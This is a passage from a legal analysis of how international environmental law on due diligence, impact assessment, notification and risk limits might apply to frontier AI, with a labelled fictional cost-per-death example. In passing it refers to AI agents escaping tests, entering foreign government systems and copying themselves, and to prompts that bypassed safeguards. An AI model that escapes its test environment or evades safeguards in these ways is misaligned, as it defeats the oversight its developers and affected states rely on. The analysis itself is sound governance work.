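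Air readings could override the tables. The smelter had to cut emissions by four tons an hour if the recorder at Columbia Gardens, six miles below it, showed at least 0.3 parts per million of sulphur dioxide for two consecutive 20-minute periods in the growing season and the wind was unfavourable. If turbulence was also low, it had to stop emissions completely. Outside the growing season, when there were no crops to injure, the threshold was 0.5 parts per million for three consecutive 20-minute periods. In rain or snow, the smelter had to cut emissions by two tons an hour.

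The company had to keep three recorders running, at least until the end of 1942, and send both governments a monthly account of its sulphur. Investigators from either government could inspect the plant. After 1942 either government could ask for changes, and if the other refused, each would appoint a scientist to decide. If those two disagreed, they would choose a third, and the majority's decision would be final.

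The United States had proposed something closer to a fixed limit, under which the company would owe a set sum whenever a recorder measured more than a given concentration for a given time. The tribunal rejected the proposal because it would unnecessarily hamper the smelter. Compensation depended on damage instead. If the company followed every rule and the fumes still caused damage, it would owe compensation once the governments had arranged how to handle claims. The smelter also had to emit less than the permitted maximum whenever careful operation required it.

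Seven weeks after the decision, the two scientists noticed a mistake in these carefully prepared limits. Read literally, the zero in the tables would often have shut down the whole smelter, because small amounts of gas always escape from a blast furnace. The tribunal confirmed that the limits applied only to untreated gas from the roasting plants.

The tribunal could set such precise limits because the harm was frequent and measurable. It had automatic records going back to 1931, and the scientists could soon see the effect of changing the operating rules. A regulator could collect similar records for some AI failures, such as how often agents under test try to reach outside systems or how often filters let forbidden answers through. But nobody can vary the safeguards against catastrophes such as pandemics and count how many occur.

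### The mills at Fray Bentos

The River Uruguay forms the border between Argentina and Uruguay. In 1975 the two countries agreed on a treaty for its use, the Statute of the River Uruguay. The treaty set up a joint commission, CARU (from its Spanish initials), and required each country to inform the commission before undertaking works that might affect the river.

Maljean-Dubois and Richard, in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*, trace the dispute to two projects on the Uruguayan bank near the city of Fray Bentos, opposite the Argentine region of Gualeguaychú. The Spanish backers of the first mill began construction in November 2005 and abandoned it in September 2006. The Finnish company Botnia built the second, called Orion, a few kilometres downstream. Payne (2010), in a commentary also called *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*, notes that Orion was one of the largest pulp mills in the world,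 that Uruguay authorised it in 2005 over Argentina's strenuous objections, and that it had been operating since November 2007. Argentina took Uruguay to the ICJ on 4 May 2006, before Orion began operating.

Argentina won on procedure but lost on substance. The International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had issued the first environmental authorisations for both mills without informing CARU. Uruguay pointed out that the companies had given CARU information, but the Court held that the duty lay with the state and that information from a company was no substitute. It declared a procedural breach by thirteen votes to one, but refused Argentina's request to have the Orion mill dismantled and held that the declaration was a sufficient remedy.

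The judges needed no number for this half of the case, since Uruguay had either informed CARU in time or it had not.

The Court also held that general international law now requires a state to carry out an environmental impact assessment before a proposed industrial activity goes ahead if the activity may do significant harm across a border, in particular to a shared resource. According to the Climate Litigation Database's summary of paragraphs 204 and 205 of the judgment, the Court found that international law had not defined what the assessment must contain, so each state determines this in its own legislation. Argentina had relied on guidelines from the UN Environment Programme, but the Court found that Uruguay had to take them into account without being bound by them, and that they set no minimum contents. Later cases have partly defined what an assessment must contain.

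The other half of the case concerned pollution, and the judges went through the figures pollutant by pollutant. They began with CARU's rulebook, the Digest. Global Issues' *World Court Highlights Environmental Vulnerability of Uruguay River* (2010) reports that the Digest set general limits on only a few industrial effluents, such as hydrocarbons and oils and greases, and left the rest to each country. A pulp mill discharges many other substances, and where CARU had no standard for one, the Court used Uruguay's own regulations and the limits in the mill's permit.

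The Court judged the mill's technology against the European Commission's 2001 reference guide to the best available techniques in the pulp and paper industry, meaning the most effective methods that a plant can adopt at reasonable cost. Neither Argentina nor Uruguay had helped write the guide, but both referred to it in court as the industry standard. According to the guide, the Kraft process, which the mill used, already accounted for about 80 per cent of world pulp production. The Court found no evidence that the mill's discharges per tonne of pulp were out of line with the best available techniques.

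Some readings exceeded the limits. The river contained more phosphorus than the 0.025 milligrams per litre that Uruguay allowed, but it had done so before the mill opened. The mill added about 15 tonnes a year to a total that Uruguay put at 19,000 tonnes, and Uruguay was arranging to treat the sewage of Fray Bentos to compensate. The Court concluded that exceeding the phosphorus limit did not breach the treaty. In January 2008 the mill's discharge of chlorine compounds reached 13 milligrams per litre, against a permitted maximum of six, but the Court saw no convincing evidence that this was more than an isolated episode.

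In the pulp mill case, the International Court of Justice found by eleven votes to three that Uruguay had not breached its duty to prevent pollution. Two of the dissenting judges, Awn Shawkat Al-Khasawneh and Bruno Simma, objected that the Court should not have weighed contested science without appointing its own experts. The Trail tribunal, which decided the smelter case, had waited to set its numbers until scientists had worked for it for nearly three years.

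### Where 1.5 °C came from

When the ICJ gave its climate opinion in 2025, it could refer to a numerical temperature goal that governments had spent years negotiating. The Paris Agreement of 2015 commits its parties to holding global warming "well below 2 °C" above pre-industrial levels and pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C. Small island states, some of which may not survive higher seas, had pressed for the lower figure. The governments in Paris asked the IPCC to study warming of 1.5 °C, and in 2018 it reported that the risks were markedly lower than at 2 °C. At their conferences in Glasgow in 2021 and Dubai in 2023, the parties resolved to pursue efforts towards 1.5 °C.

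The Court treated these decisions as agreements among the parties on how to interpret their treaty. It concluded in paragraph 224 that 1.5 °C had become their "agreed primary temperature goal". The IPCC had compared the consequences of different temperatures and left the choice to governments.

This goal reduced each government's freedom to decide what its national climate plan contains. The Court held that the plans together must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5 °C, and that diligence requires each party to take measures that can make an adequate contribution. A judge can therefore ask how a plan relates to the common goal, and a government that offered a token plan would have trouble answering.

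However, the Court did not divide the remaining emissions among countries. Governments that accept the 1.5 °C limit can still disagree about how much each must cut, because they weigh past emissions, wealth and population differently. A global cap on AI risk would leave the same problem. If states agreed to keep the yearly probability of catastrophe below one in 100 million, they would still have to decide how much of that risk each developer's country could create.

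Foster, in *Stringent due diligence under customary international law*, points to a part of the opinion that matters for states that have no number yet. Under customary law, states must co-operate to arrive at concrete emission targets, or at least a method for working out each state's contribution (paragraph 305). They do not have to conclude a treaty, but they must make good-faith efforts to find some form of collective action (paragraph 304). The customary duties also supply a standard for judging whether existing treaties are still sufficient (paragraph 308). This duty to work towards numbers concerns the environment, and extending it to AI would require the same disputed argument as extending the duty of prevention.

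Foster also points out that customary duties continue to bind the United States after it leaves the Paris Agreement, which it did in January 2026. But the 1.5 °C goal belongs to the treaty, so for a country outside it the goal is a standard of comparison and does not bind that country directly.

### Who supplied the numbers, and with whose consent

In all three cases, judges used figures that states had helped to set or had accepted. Canada did not write the sulphur limits, but it had promised in a treaty to obey them and had nominated one of the two scientists who designed them. Argentina and Uruguay jointly ran the commission whose standards the ICJ applied, and Uruguay had set the other limits itself. Almost every government in the world had taken part in choosing 1.5 °C. The European guide to pulp mills comes closest to an outside standard, but both sides had accepted it before the Court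 used it.

On this reading, the cases weigh against using due diligence to replace an agreed level of AI risk. The duty was general, but states or their nominees had supplied the figures needed to apply it. Without those figures, the Trail tribunal could have told Canada to stop the damage but not how to run the plant. The ICJ could have asked governments for ambitious climate plans but would have had little to measure them against.

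On another reading, the numbers were evidence of care and not the duty itself. The strongest support for this reading is that crossing or respecting a limit did not settle the legal outcome, as it would have if the numbers had defined the duty. Phosphorus in Uruguay's river exceeded a legal limit, but this did not put Uruguay in breach. The smelter could stay within every limit and still owe compensation. In the climate opinion, full compliance with the treaties only "suggests" that a state has met its customary duties.

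Other cases support this reading because responsibility did not depend on numbers. Albania was responsible because it did not warn ships about mines, and the court did not have to decide how many mines were tolerable. Switzerland accepted responsibility for poor regulation after the Sandoz spill without an agreed limit on accidents. In the pulp mills dispute, Argentina won the procedural half of its case, which needed no figures.

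The second reading is the better account of the law, but it leaves a practical problem for AI. Without an agreed figure, the complaining state has to prove insufficient care by other means, which is much easier for some failures than for others. If a government ignored a warning or never required a test, the omission is plain. If it required tests and safeguards but arguably not enough of them, judges are likely to fall back on the standards of the state of origin, as the ICJ did where CARU had no limits. For an American developer, that would mean American standards, which the affected state had no part in making.

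### What could fill the gap for AI

The AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 came closest to producing agreed AI thresholds. Sixteen companies promised to define the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable without adequate safeguards. Twenty-seven governments, including the United States but not China, and the EU declared a shared intention to identify thresholds of their own. The governments hoped to have proposals by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but that summit produced no common thresholds. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 2026, a declaration by a small group of governments and companies, set no common risk limits either.

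The companies did publish thresholds, some with figures. OpenAI's 2025 framework defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California's frontier AI law sets a far lower threshold for catastrophic risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, from one incident. These figures set how bad an outcome must be before a rule applies, but neither document gives a tolerable probability. OpenAI's framework also allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones.

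Company thresholds have the weakest claim to consent, since no affected state helped set them. They are still useful as evidence of knowledge, much as the smelter's payments to farmers showed that the company knew about the damage. Once a developer announces that a model has crossed its threshold for biological misuse, the developer's government can hardly argue that the danger was unforeseeable. If the developer then released the model without the safeguards its framework requires, a government that did nothing would have a poor defence. California has made this argument easier by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. But a company that sets a high threshold and stays below it has shown only that it met its own standard.

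Like the European guide to pulp mills, the EU code of practice describes what competent firms do. It sets no limit on risk, but it does contain some numbers for conduct. A signatory must send the authorities a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and within ten for a death. A judge could apply these deadlines without estimating any probability. They would not have solved the whole problem in 2026, because they start only when the company becomes aware of the incident, and OpenAI did not notice the Hugging Face break-in for days.

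An affected state could cite the *Pulp Mills* judgment to argue that a court may use a European document in a dispute between countries outside Europe. The United States would answer that Argentina and Uruguay had both accepted the European guide used in that case, but that it has never accepted the code itself. American companies' signatures on the code do not count as consent by the United States, but they do show that the measures are feasible, and the ICJ used the guide to establish feasibility too.

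Technical standards have a better claim to broad consent. The AI committee run jointly by two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, includes the American and Chinese national standards organisations. Its main standard so far, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), sets out how an organisation should manage AI risks but lets it choose its own criteria for accepting them. A judge could use the standard to check whether a developer had a process for managing them, but not whether the result was safe enough.

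An older IEC standard, IEC 61508, addresses a similar difficulty. It covers electronic systems that keep dangerous machinery safe, and at its strictest level a continuously operating system must fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours. Engineers can calculate that rate for hardware whose parts wear out at known speeds, but not for design errors in software. For those errors, the standard prescribes development and testing methods that become more demanding as the required level rises. An AI standard on this model would suit a duty of care well, since it would tie stricter methods to graver dangers without requiring anyone to calculate the probability of a catastrophe. Somebody would still have to decide which methods are strict enough for each danger.

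The UN's scientific panel on AI could provide the science for a limit on AI risk, as the IPCC did for the 1.5 °C goal. Its mandate calls for reports that are relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive", so it may not recommend a limit itself. The IPCC works under a similar restriction, which did not prevent a goal because governments were meeting every year under a treaty and could turn its findings into one. The UN's new dialogue on AI governance also brings governments together, but it has no comparable power to adopt goals that parties must pursue. If the panel reported next year that a certain safeguard cuts the risk of AI-assisted pandemics tenfold, a diligent government would have to consider that science, but the finding would not become a shared goal until governments adopted it.

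A more modest route would be to follow Trail, where only two governments had to agree, and only about one plant. After the intrusion into an Australian government website, Australia and the United States could each appoint an expert, study how agents escape from tests, and try out limits on what agents may connect to while the experts monitor the results. The company could report every attempted escape to both governments each month, as the smelter reported its sulphur. The United States would have to agree, as Canada did in 1935. Canada had a reason to agree, because its company had already admitted the damage and paid some of the farmers.

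## Assessing, authorising, notifying and consulting

Even without an agreed risk level, a judge can check whether a government studied the danger before it let a project start, and whether it told those at risk. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, a state should find out whether an activity could do significant harm abroad, assess that harm, and decide whether to permit the activity. It should also notify and consult the states at risk, monitor the activity once it begins, and warn those states immediately in an emergency. Customary law may not require every step. The best evidence of which steps it requires comes from two cases, one about a dredging project and the other about a road.

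### The dredging and the road

Along part of the border between Nicaragua and Costa Rica, the San Juan River belongs to Nicaragua and its right bank to Costa Rica. In 2010 Nicaragua was dredging the river to improve navigation. It also cut a channel through a wetland that both countries claimed, and stationed soldiers there. Around the end of that year Costa Rica began building Route 1856, a road of nearly 160 kilometres, 108 of them beside the river. Each country sued the other, and the International Court of Justice decided both cases in one judgment, *Certain Activities Carried Out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2015).

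The Court held that before a state starts an activity that could harm another state's environment, it must find out whether there is a risk of significant cross-border harm (paragraph 104). If there is, it must carry out an impact assessment. If the assessment confirms the risk, the state must notify the other state and consult it in good faith, where that is necessary to work out how to prevent or reduce the harm. The pulp mills judgment had referred to industrial activities, but the Court now said that the principle applies to proposed activities generally. This makes it easier to apply the principle to software, though the case still concerned environmental harm.

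Nicaragua met its procedural obligations. In 2006 it studied how the dredging would affect its own environment, and the study also concluded that the work would not significantly reduce the flow of the Colorado River in Costa Rica. Experts for both countries later agreed. Because there was no risk of significant harm, Nicaragua did not have to carry out a cross-border assessment or notify Costa Rica.

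Costa Rica failed at the first step, a preliminary assessment of the risk. Its lawyers said that officials had made one when they decided to build the road, but they produced no evidence of it. The Court therefore judged the risk itself and found that the project carried a risk of significant harm from sediment. About half of the riverside stretch lay within 100 metres of the bank, and some of it within five metres. Builders would cut through forest and across slopes in a region exposed to hurricanes and earthquakes, near protected wetlands in both countries.

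Costa Rica also argued that there was an emergency, because Nicaraguan soldiers had occupied the wetland and it might have to evacuate the area. The Court found no emergency that justified building this road without an assessment, so it did not decide whether an emergency can excuse a state from assessing. Construction was going to take years, the road reached only part of the area, and Costa Rica proclaimed the emergency in February 2011, after work had begun. An exemption in Costa Rican law did not affect its international duty to assess. Costa Rica produced studies in 2012, 2013 and 2015, but they examined stretches it had already built and did not evaluate the risk of future harm.

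The judges held unanimously that Costa Rica had breached its duty to assess. Nicaragua did not prove significant harm, since experts estimated that the road contributed at most 2 per cent of the river's sediment. It therefore received a declaration that Costa Rica had broken the law, and neither compensation nor an order to restore the land. (Nicaragua had to compensate Costa Rica for the channels in the wetland, which the Court found to be Costa Rican. McIntyre notes that in 2018 the Court put a monetary value on the ecological damage.)

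Sulyok (2025), in *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?*, considers another technology without a treaty, cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight with aerosols or similar methods. Sulyok argues that a state can breach the duty of prevention before any harm occurs, but says no judgment had yet found such a breach without material harm. The road judgment comes close, because the Court found that Costa Rica had breached the duty to assess even though it dismissed the claim that Costa Rica had failed to prevent harm. That is more than the International Law Commission's early drafts would have allowed. According to Pemmaraju, Robert Quentin-Baxter proposed that other states should have no right of action when a state failed to take a procedural step, and his successor, Julio Barbosa, would have allowed redress only if harm followed.

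However, because Costa Rica had made no assessment, the Court saw no need to decide whether Costa Rica should have notified Nicaragua. A government that never studies a danger may thus avoid a finding that it also failed to notify its neighbours.

### Screening and assessing a model

Costa Rica might have had a defence if there had been a record of the preliminary assessment. For a new AI model, such a record could be a few pages on how much computing power the developer plans to use, what tools the model will control and who will have access to it, and most models would need nothing more.

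The EU's AI Act of 2024 already screens models by the amount of computation used to train them. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan their computing in advance, so the notice can fall due before training ends. This test is crude and would miss a smaller model trained specifically on dangerous biology.

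The assessment has to come before the activity, and waiting until just before public release can be too late, because several of the 2026 intrusions happened during tests. A careful government would therefore want an assessment before a large training run, another before staff connect the model to the internet or let it operate computers, and another before release. Nobody can measure a model's abilities before it is trained, but the first assessment can still examine how the developer will protect the weights, how it will isolate the test computers, and which results during training would make it stop.

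The International Law Commission also expects a fresh decision for any "major change", including the large-scale use of new technology in an existing activity. Giving a chatbot control of its users' computers would be a major change, as would publishing the weights of a model that had run only on the company's servers, but a minor update would not be.

Each state decides what an assessment contains, but under the Commission's commentary it should evaluate possible harm abroad. The commentary cites the detailed list in a 1991 European convention on cross-border assessment, which includes alternatives to the project, the option of doing nothing, and gaps in knowledge. For an AI model, the alternatives might be to keep the weights private or to admit only vetted customers, and the gaps would include whatever the tests could not establish. The developer normally does the study, but the Commission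 presumes that the state will appoint an authority to evaluate it and will accept responsibility for that authority's conclusions.

None of the main states of origin does all of this. The EU's written rules come closest. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, and signatories of the code of practice must give the European Commission's AI Office a report on each such model by the time they put it on the market. But the article covers only systemic risks "at Union level", so a developer could satisfy that wording without considering people elsewhere. This hardly matters for a pandemic, which would reach Europe too, but it matters more for safeguards that work in English and French and fail in Zulu.

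No US federal statute requires an assessment of a frontier model's dangers. The Commerce Department's testing centre examines models by agreement with their developers. California's law requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments before or when they release a new model. These developers must also send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. The law's definition of catastrophic risk has no geographical limit, so deaths abroad count as much as deaths in California. However, no Californian authority has to evaluate the assessments and take responsibility for the result.

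International law treats California's conduct as conduct of the United States. The federal government can therefore cite the Californian law in its own defence, but it cannot blame California for the omissions.

China requires companies to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The assessment mostly concerns content, such as material that violates "core socialist values". The rules do not apply to a company that offers nothing to the public in mainland China, so such a company would not have to study what a model it publishes for download might do abroad.

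### Permission

Article 6 of the 2001 articles requires a hazardous activity to have the state's authorisation before it begins. The state may choose the form of authorisation. It must also extend the requirement to existing activities after a reasonable period and, where necessary, withdraw authorisation from operators that break its terms.

Neither the EU nor the United States requires permission to train or release a frontier model. The European Commission can restrict a model afterwards, but a developer that has filed its documents does not have to wait for an answer. China's registration system works much like a permit, but it concerns content. If the authorisation requirement in Article 6 is customary law, the governments that host most frontier developers are not complying with it. The requirement may not be customary law, at least as a separate duty. The Court did not include permission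 in the sequence of steps it set out in its 2015 judgment, though it had no reason to discuss it because both governments were carrying out their own projects.

Requiring a permit is still useful to anyone judging a state, because they can check whether the assessment came before the permit. If the government makes no decision about a model, they can only compare the assessment's date with that of the company's own launch. A light permit requirement would be enough. The developer would file its assessment, wait 30 days, and be free to go ahead unless officials objected.

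### Telling every country

Under Article 8, a state whose assessment shows a risk must notify the states at risk and send them the technical information behind the assessment, including the analysis. It should then wait up to six months for their replies before it decides whether to authorise the activity. The drafters mostly had in mind activities that affect a few neighbouring states, whereas an AI model on the internet may affect every country.

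Under the International Law Commission's articles on preventing transboundary harm, a government may share information that concerns many states through a competent international organisation while the activity is under way. If it discovers only later that another state is at risk, it must notify that state then. No organisation does for AI what the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear accidents. The nearest existing channel is a UN directory, open since 2024, of officials whom governments can contact about cyber incidents.

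In a workable arrangement, the state of origin would send every government a short notice describing the model, the dangers found and the safeguards. It would send a fuller file to states with a particular reason to worry, for example because agents from the same company had already entered their systems or the safeguards performed badly in their languages.

Article 14 lets the state of origin withhold industrial secrets and information "vital" to its national security. For a frontier model, this would cover the weights, the training methods and details of software flaws the model had found. It would also cover the prompts that got past the biological safeguards, since sending those to 190 governments would create a new danger. The state must still provide as much information as it can, and the Commission's commentary gives as examples a general description of the risk and the type and extent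 of possible harm. A government could therefore withhold the details of how a model helps to make a pathogen, but it would have little basis for withholding the fact that the model can help.

Under present rules, developers report mainly to their own regulators. Californian officials may pass incident reports to the federal government, but no one has to pass them to a foreign government. The EU is a partial exception, because American developers file documents directly in Brussels. Those filings would not fulfil any duty the United States has to notify other states, because the state must do this itself, as the court ruled against Uruguay in the pulp mills case.

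Article 13 adds a duty to inform the people at risk, including those abroad, and to find out their views. People abroad can read the summaries that California requires developers to publish, but no official asks for their views.

### Consulting without a veto

Any state concerned can ask for consultations under Article 9. The states should agree on a time limit at the start and look for a solution based on an "equitable balance of interests". If they fail to agree, the state of origin may go ahead, but it must still take the other side's interests into account. The Commission refused to give states at risk a veto, partly because a state could then block a project by negotiating in bad faith.

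Article 10 lists what to weigh: the degree of risk and the means of reducing it, the benefits to the state of origin, the cost of prevention, and whether the operator could do the same thing more safely. It also includes each side's willingness to help pay for prevention and the standards that the state at risk applies to its own industry. The list gives no weights, but it improves the discussion because each side has to address specific points. India, for example, could offer testers for a dozen Indian languages and expect the developer to use them. A government that lets its own companies publish similar models would have trouble objecting to an American one.

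If open models trail the best closed ones by three to six months, as Perrigo reports, a six-month wait before every release could use up the developer's lead. But six months is a maximum, and governments could consult once a year on a developer's testing and release rules instead of discussing each model.

Under Article 11, a state that has received no notice can request it if it has reasonable grounds and provides a documented explanation. The state of origin must then either notify it or give documented reasons for refusing. If those reasons do not satisfy the requesting state, the two must consult promptly. During consultations, the requesting state can ask for feasible measures to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, for a temporary suspension of the activity. Australia had stronger grounds than most states would after an OpenAI agent entered one of its government websites. It could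 have sent the United States the server logs and asked for connected tests of similar agents to stop during consultations. Customary law probably does not provide for suspension, since the ICJ's sequence includes no such step.

### Watching and warning

In the pulp mills case the ICJ held that a state must monitor a project's effects, where necessary throughout its life. For a model on a company's servers, this means watching for misuse and testing again when somebody finds a new way round the safeguards. Signatories to the EU code generally update the report on their most capable models at least every six months. Under Article 12 of the 2001 articles, states exchange information about an activity's risks while it lasts, and afterwards if it leaves something dangerous behind. The International Law Commission's example is nuclear waste. Published model weights can also remain dangerous after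 the developer has stopped work on the model.

Emergencies call for much faster notification. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. States adopted a convention on early notification that September. As Takano (2018) notes in *Due Diligence Obligations and Transboundary Environmental Harm*, the convention also covers accidents that are only likely to release radioactive material, so a state may have to give warning before anything crosses a border.

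Article 17 of the 2001 articles requires a warning "without delay", which the International Law Commission interprets as immediately upon learning of the emergency, by the fastest means available. The warning might follow the nuclear convention, which covers the time and place of the accident, its cause, its likely development and the protective measures taken. For an escaped agent, it would cover which systems the agent entered, what credentials it holds, whether it has copied itself, and how to recognise and block it.

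National deadlines are slower and apply to reports from companies. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. The EU code's deadlines start at two days. China has the fastest rule, though it covers cybersecurity incidents in general. Operators of critical infrastructure must report the more serious ones within an hour, and other network operators within four. Under all these rules, companies report to their own authorities or, in the EU's case, to a regulator where they sell, and none sets a deadline for one government to warn another. If an AI agent were in a hospital network in Manila, for example, California could receive the developer's report on the fifteenth day and not pass it on without breaking any Californian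 rule.

Article 16 requires states to prepare contingency plans, and the commentary suggests national contact points and early warning systems. A telephone line staffed at night would cost very little, so a government that hosts frontier developers would find it hard to justify not having one.

### Going through the motions

A government can document all four steps without any of them affecting the release. For example, the developer may write its assessment after fixing the launch date, an official may approve it without scrutiny, embassies may deliver notice on the morning of the release, and the two sides may meet only a month later.

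In 1957 a tribunal considered a French plan to use the water of Lake Lanoux, which feeds a river that flows into Spain. It held that consultations must be genuine and not "mere formalities". In 1969 the ICJ said that negotiations are not meaningful when one side insists on its own position "without contemplating any modification of it".

A judge can most easily check whether the assessment came before the activity, as in the case against Costa Rica. A judge can also check whether the assessment considered any alternative to the developer's plan, whether it identifies any gaps in knowledge, and whether the state of origin answered the objections it received or merely acknowledged them. Near-identical assessments for very different models would suggest that nobody had studied either model.

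If a regulator approves one model without requiring changes, that is weak evidence that its review is a formality, because the developer may have built in good safeguards before filing. But if it has reviewed 30 models and never attached a condition, asked for another test or delayed a launch, it should explain why. Its officials may have settled problems with developers informally before the filings, in which case they should have letters, earlier drafts and test results to show this.

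## A worked case: one model release under both tests

A government can follow every procedural step and still have to decide which safeguards to require. The case in this section and all its figures are fictional. No court has adopted this arithmetic, since courts list factors to weigh and give no formula. But the arithmetic clearly shows where a fixed risk level and a duty of care lead to different decisions.

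Suppose a company wants to release a model that criminals could use to start an epidemic. Without safeguards, the chance of such an epidemic is 1 in 10,000 a year, and it would kill 100,000 people, all of them abroad. That makes 10 expected deaths a year.

The company can add three safeguards, one after another. Safeguard A, a set of filters, costs $20 million a year and halves the risk, avoiding five expected deaths at $4 million each. Safeguard B, a team that checks customers' identities and reviews suspicious requests, costs $200 million and removes 80 per cent of the remaining risk, avoiding four more deaths at $50 million each. Safeguard C would confine the model to a few vetted laboratories. It would halve the risk that remains, but the company would lose $50 billion a year in business, or $100 billion for each expected death avoided.

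Under a cap of 1 in 100,000 a year, the company needs both A and B. A alone leaves a risk of 1 in 20,000, and B brings it down to the cap. The company would need B no matter how much it cost.

Under a duty of care, the answer depends on how much effort is reasonable. A state that requires companies to spend up to $10 million per expected death avoided requires only A, which leaves a risk five times higher than the cap allows. A state that sets the limit at $100 million also requires B, but not C, and reaches the same result as the cap.

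### How much governments will pay to avoid a death

The $10 million figure is realistic, because many governments put a price on reducing the risk of death. Economists call this price the value of a statistical life. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Researchers estimate the value from surveys, from what people pay for safer products, and from the wages workers give up for safer jobs.

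The US Department of Transportation updates the value of a statistical life in its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) for prices and incomes, and the value has risen from $9.1 million in 2012 to $14.2 million in 2025. Australia's Office of Impact Analysis, in *Value of statistical life* (2026), advises officials to use A$5.9 million, roughly US$3.8 million at 2025 exchange rates. Transport Scotland's *Cost per casualty by severity for GB (£) at 2022 prices*, which despite its title uses 2023 prices, gives about £2.4 million (about US$3 million) for each road death in Great Britain.

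These differences change the result for Safeguard A, which costs $4 million per expected death avoided. An official using the American value would require it, while officials using the Australian or British value would narrowly reject it. None of them would require B.

A government also has to choose which country's value of a life to use. People with higher incomes can pay more for safety, so using the value in the victims' country would make deaths in poor countries count for less. The state of origin can avoid this by applying its domestic value to everyone, much as the Swiss court in the shooting range case measured Aargau's care by how it treated its own residents. The United States would then have to explain why it would spend $14 million to save a driver in Ohio but not $4 million to save somebody in Lagos.

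These values come mostly from small, everyday risks. A government might reasonably pay more to avoid one disaster that kills 100,000 people than to avoid 100,000 separate road deaths, and the duty of prevention does not forbid this.

### When the starting risk changes

The two tests diverge further if the model starts out either more or less dangerous. The safeguards in this table cost the same and work equally well in every row.

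| Starting risk per year | Cost per death avoided, A | Cost per death avoided, B | State that pays up to $10 million | State that pays up to $100 million | Cap of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $0.4 million | $5 million | A and B, leaving 1 in 10,000 | A and B, leaving 1 in 10,000 | No release |
| 1 in 10,000 | $4 million | $50 million | A, leaving 1 in 20,000 | A and B, leaving 1 in 100,000 | A and B |
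| 1 in 100,000 | $40 million | $500 million | No safeguard | A, leaving 1 in 200,000 | No safeguard |

If the starting risk is 1 in 1,000, both states must require B, because it now avoids 40 expected deaths a year. But they would then allow the release at ten times the risk the cap permits. Under the cap, the company could not release the model, because even all three safeguards leave a risk of 1 in 20,000.

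The strongest argument for a cap is that when a model is very dangerous and further safeguards are very expensive, a state can satisfy the duty of care and still leave foreigners with ten expected deaths a year. A supporter of the duty can answer that forbidding the release would cost more than $50 billion a year, which could save far more than ten lives if governments spent it on vaccines. But the company would not spend that money on vaccines if it released the model, and the people at risk would get nothing in exchange for the danger.

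Nobody can measure a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an AI disaster, and this affects the two tests differently. Under due diligence, at $10 million per expected death avoided, the state must require A once the starting risk exceeds 1 in 25,000, and B once it exceeds 1 in 2,000. C would be worth its cost only if the disaster were certain to happen every year. So a judge who knows only that the risk lies between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 20,000 can conclude that the state should have required A and did not have to require B. Under the cap, a risk in that range could lead to either a release with safeguards or an outright ban. Due diligence's advantage is limited because expert estimates of AI risk differ by much more than the judge's range. If they ran from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, the judge could not reach a conclusion about A or B under either test.

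A cap on the probability of disaster also doesn't reflect how large the disaster would be. If the model could kill all eight billion people alive, a starting risk of 1 in 10,000 would mean 800,000 expected deaths a year. With A and B in place, safeguard C would prevent 40,000 of those deaths at $1.25 million each, so both states would have to require it, but the cap would still require only A and B. Whoever writes the cap can correct for this by setting lower limits for worse outcomes, as Russell did in moving from a nuclear meltdown to human extinction.

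The cost-per-death test has a particular problem with extinction. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which applies safety-engineering methods to frontier AI, points out that the severity of an existential catastrophe can look infinite, in which case even a negligible probability would justify any cost. Counting only people alive today gives a finite answer, but anyone who cares about future generations will think it far too low.

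### A cheap safeguard below the cap

The duty of care can also be stricter than the cap. Suppose a second company's model carries a risk of 1 in 1,000,000 a year, a tenth of the cap. The expected toll is one death every ten years. A safeguard that costs $100,000 a year would halve the risk, at $2 million per expected death avoided. That is less than the American, Australian and British values.

A government that let the company leave out this safeguard would comply with the cap but might breach its duty of diligence. A court could still find no breach if it judged the risk too small to trigger the duty, or the evidence that the safeguard works too weak.

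Failures to take cheap precautions like this one may be common. The poorly isolated tests behind several of the 2026 intrusions are examples. To enforce a cap, a regulator would have to show that the escaped agents pushed the yearly probability of catastrophe over the limit, which would be very hard to prove, while under the duty it would only have to show that the danger was foreseeable and the precaution was cheap.

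### "As low as reasonably practicable"

British safety law has long used a test like the one in the state that pays up to $100 million. Employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which specialists usually call ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". *ALARP "at a glance"*, published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, quotes the Court of Appeal's explanation in *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner's death. The employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a precaution only if there is "a gross disproportion" between them. The paper *ALARP* contrasts this with ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which a safety improvement is worth making only if its benefits at least equal its cost.

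No court has fixed how much disproportion counts as gross. HSE gives rules of thumb that go back to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Costs can reach three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice for low risks to the public and ten times for high ones before the disproportion is gross. With the British value of £2.4 million per expected death avoided, the limit for the public is about $6 million to $30 million per death. In the fictional case, that would make A compulsory and B optional under either public multiplier.

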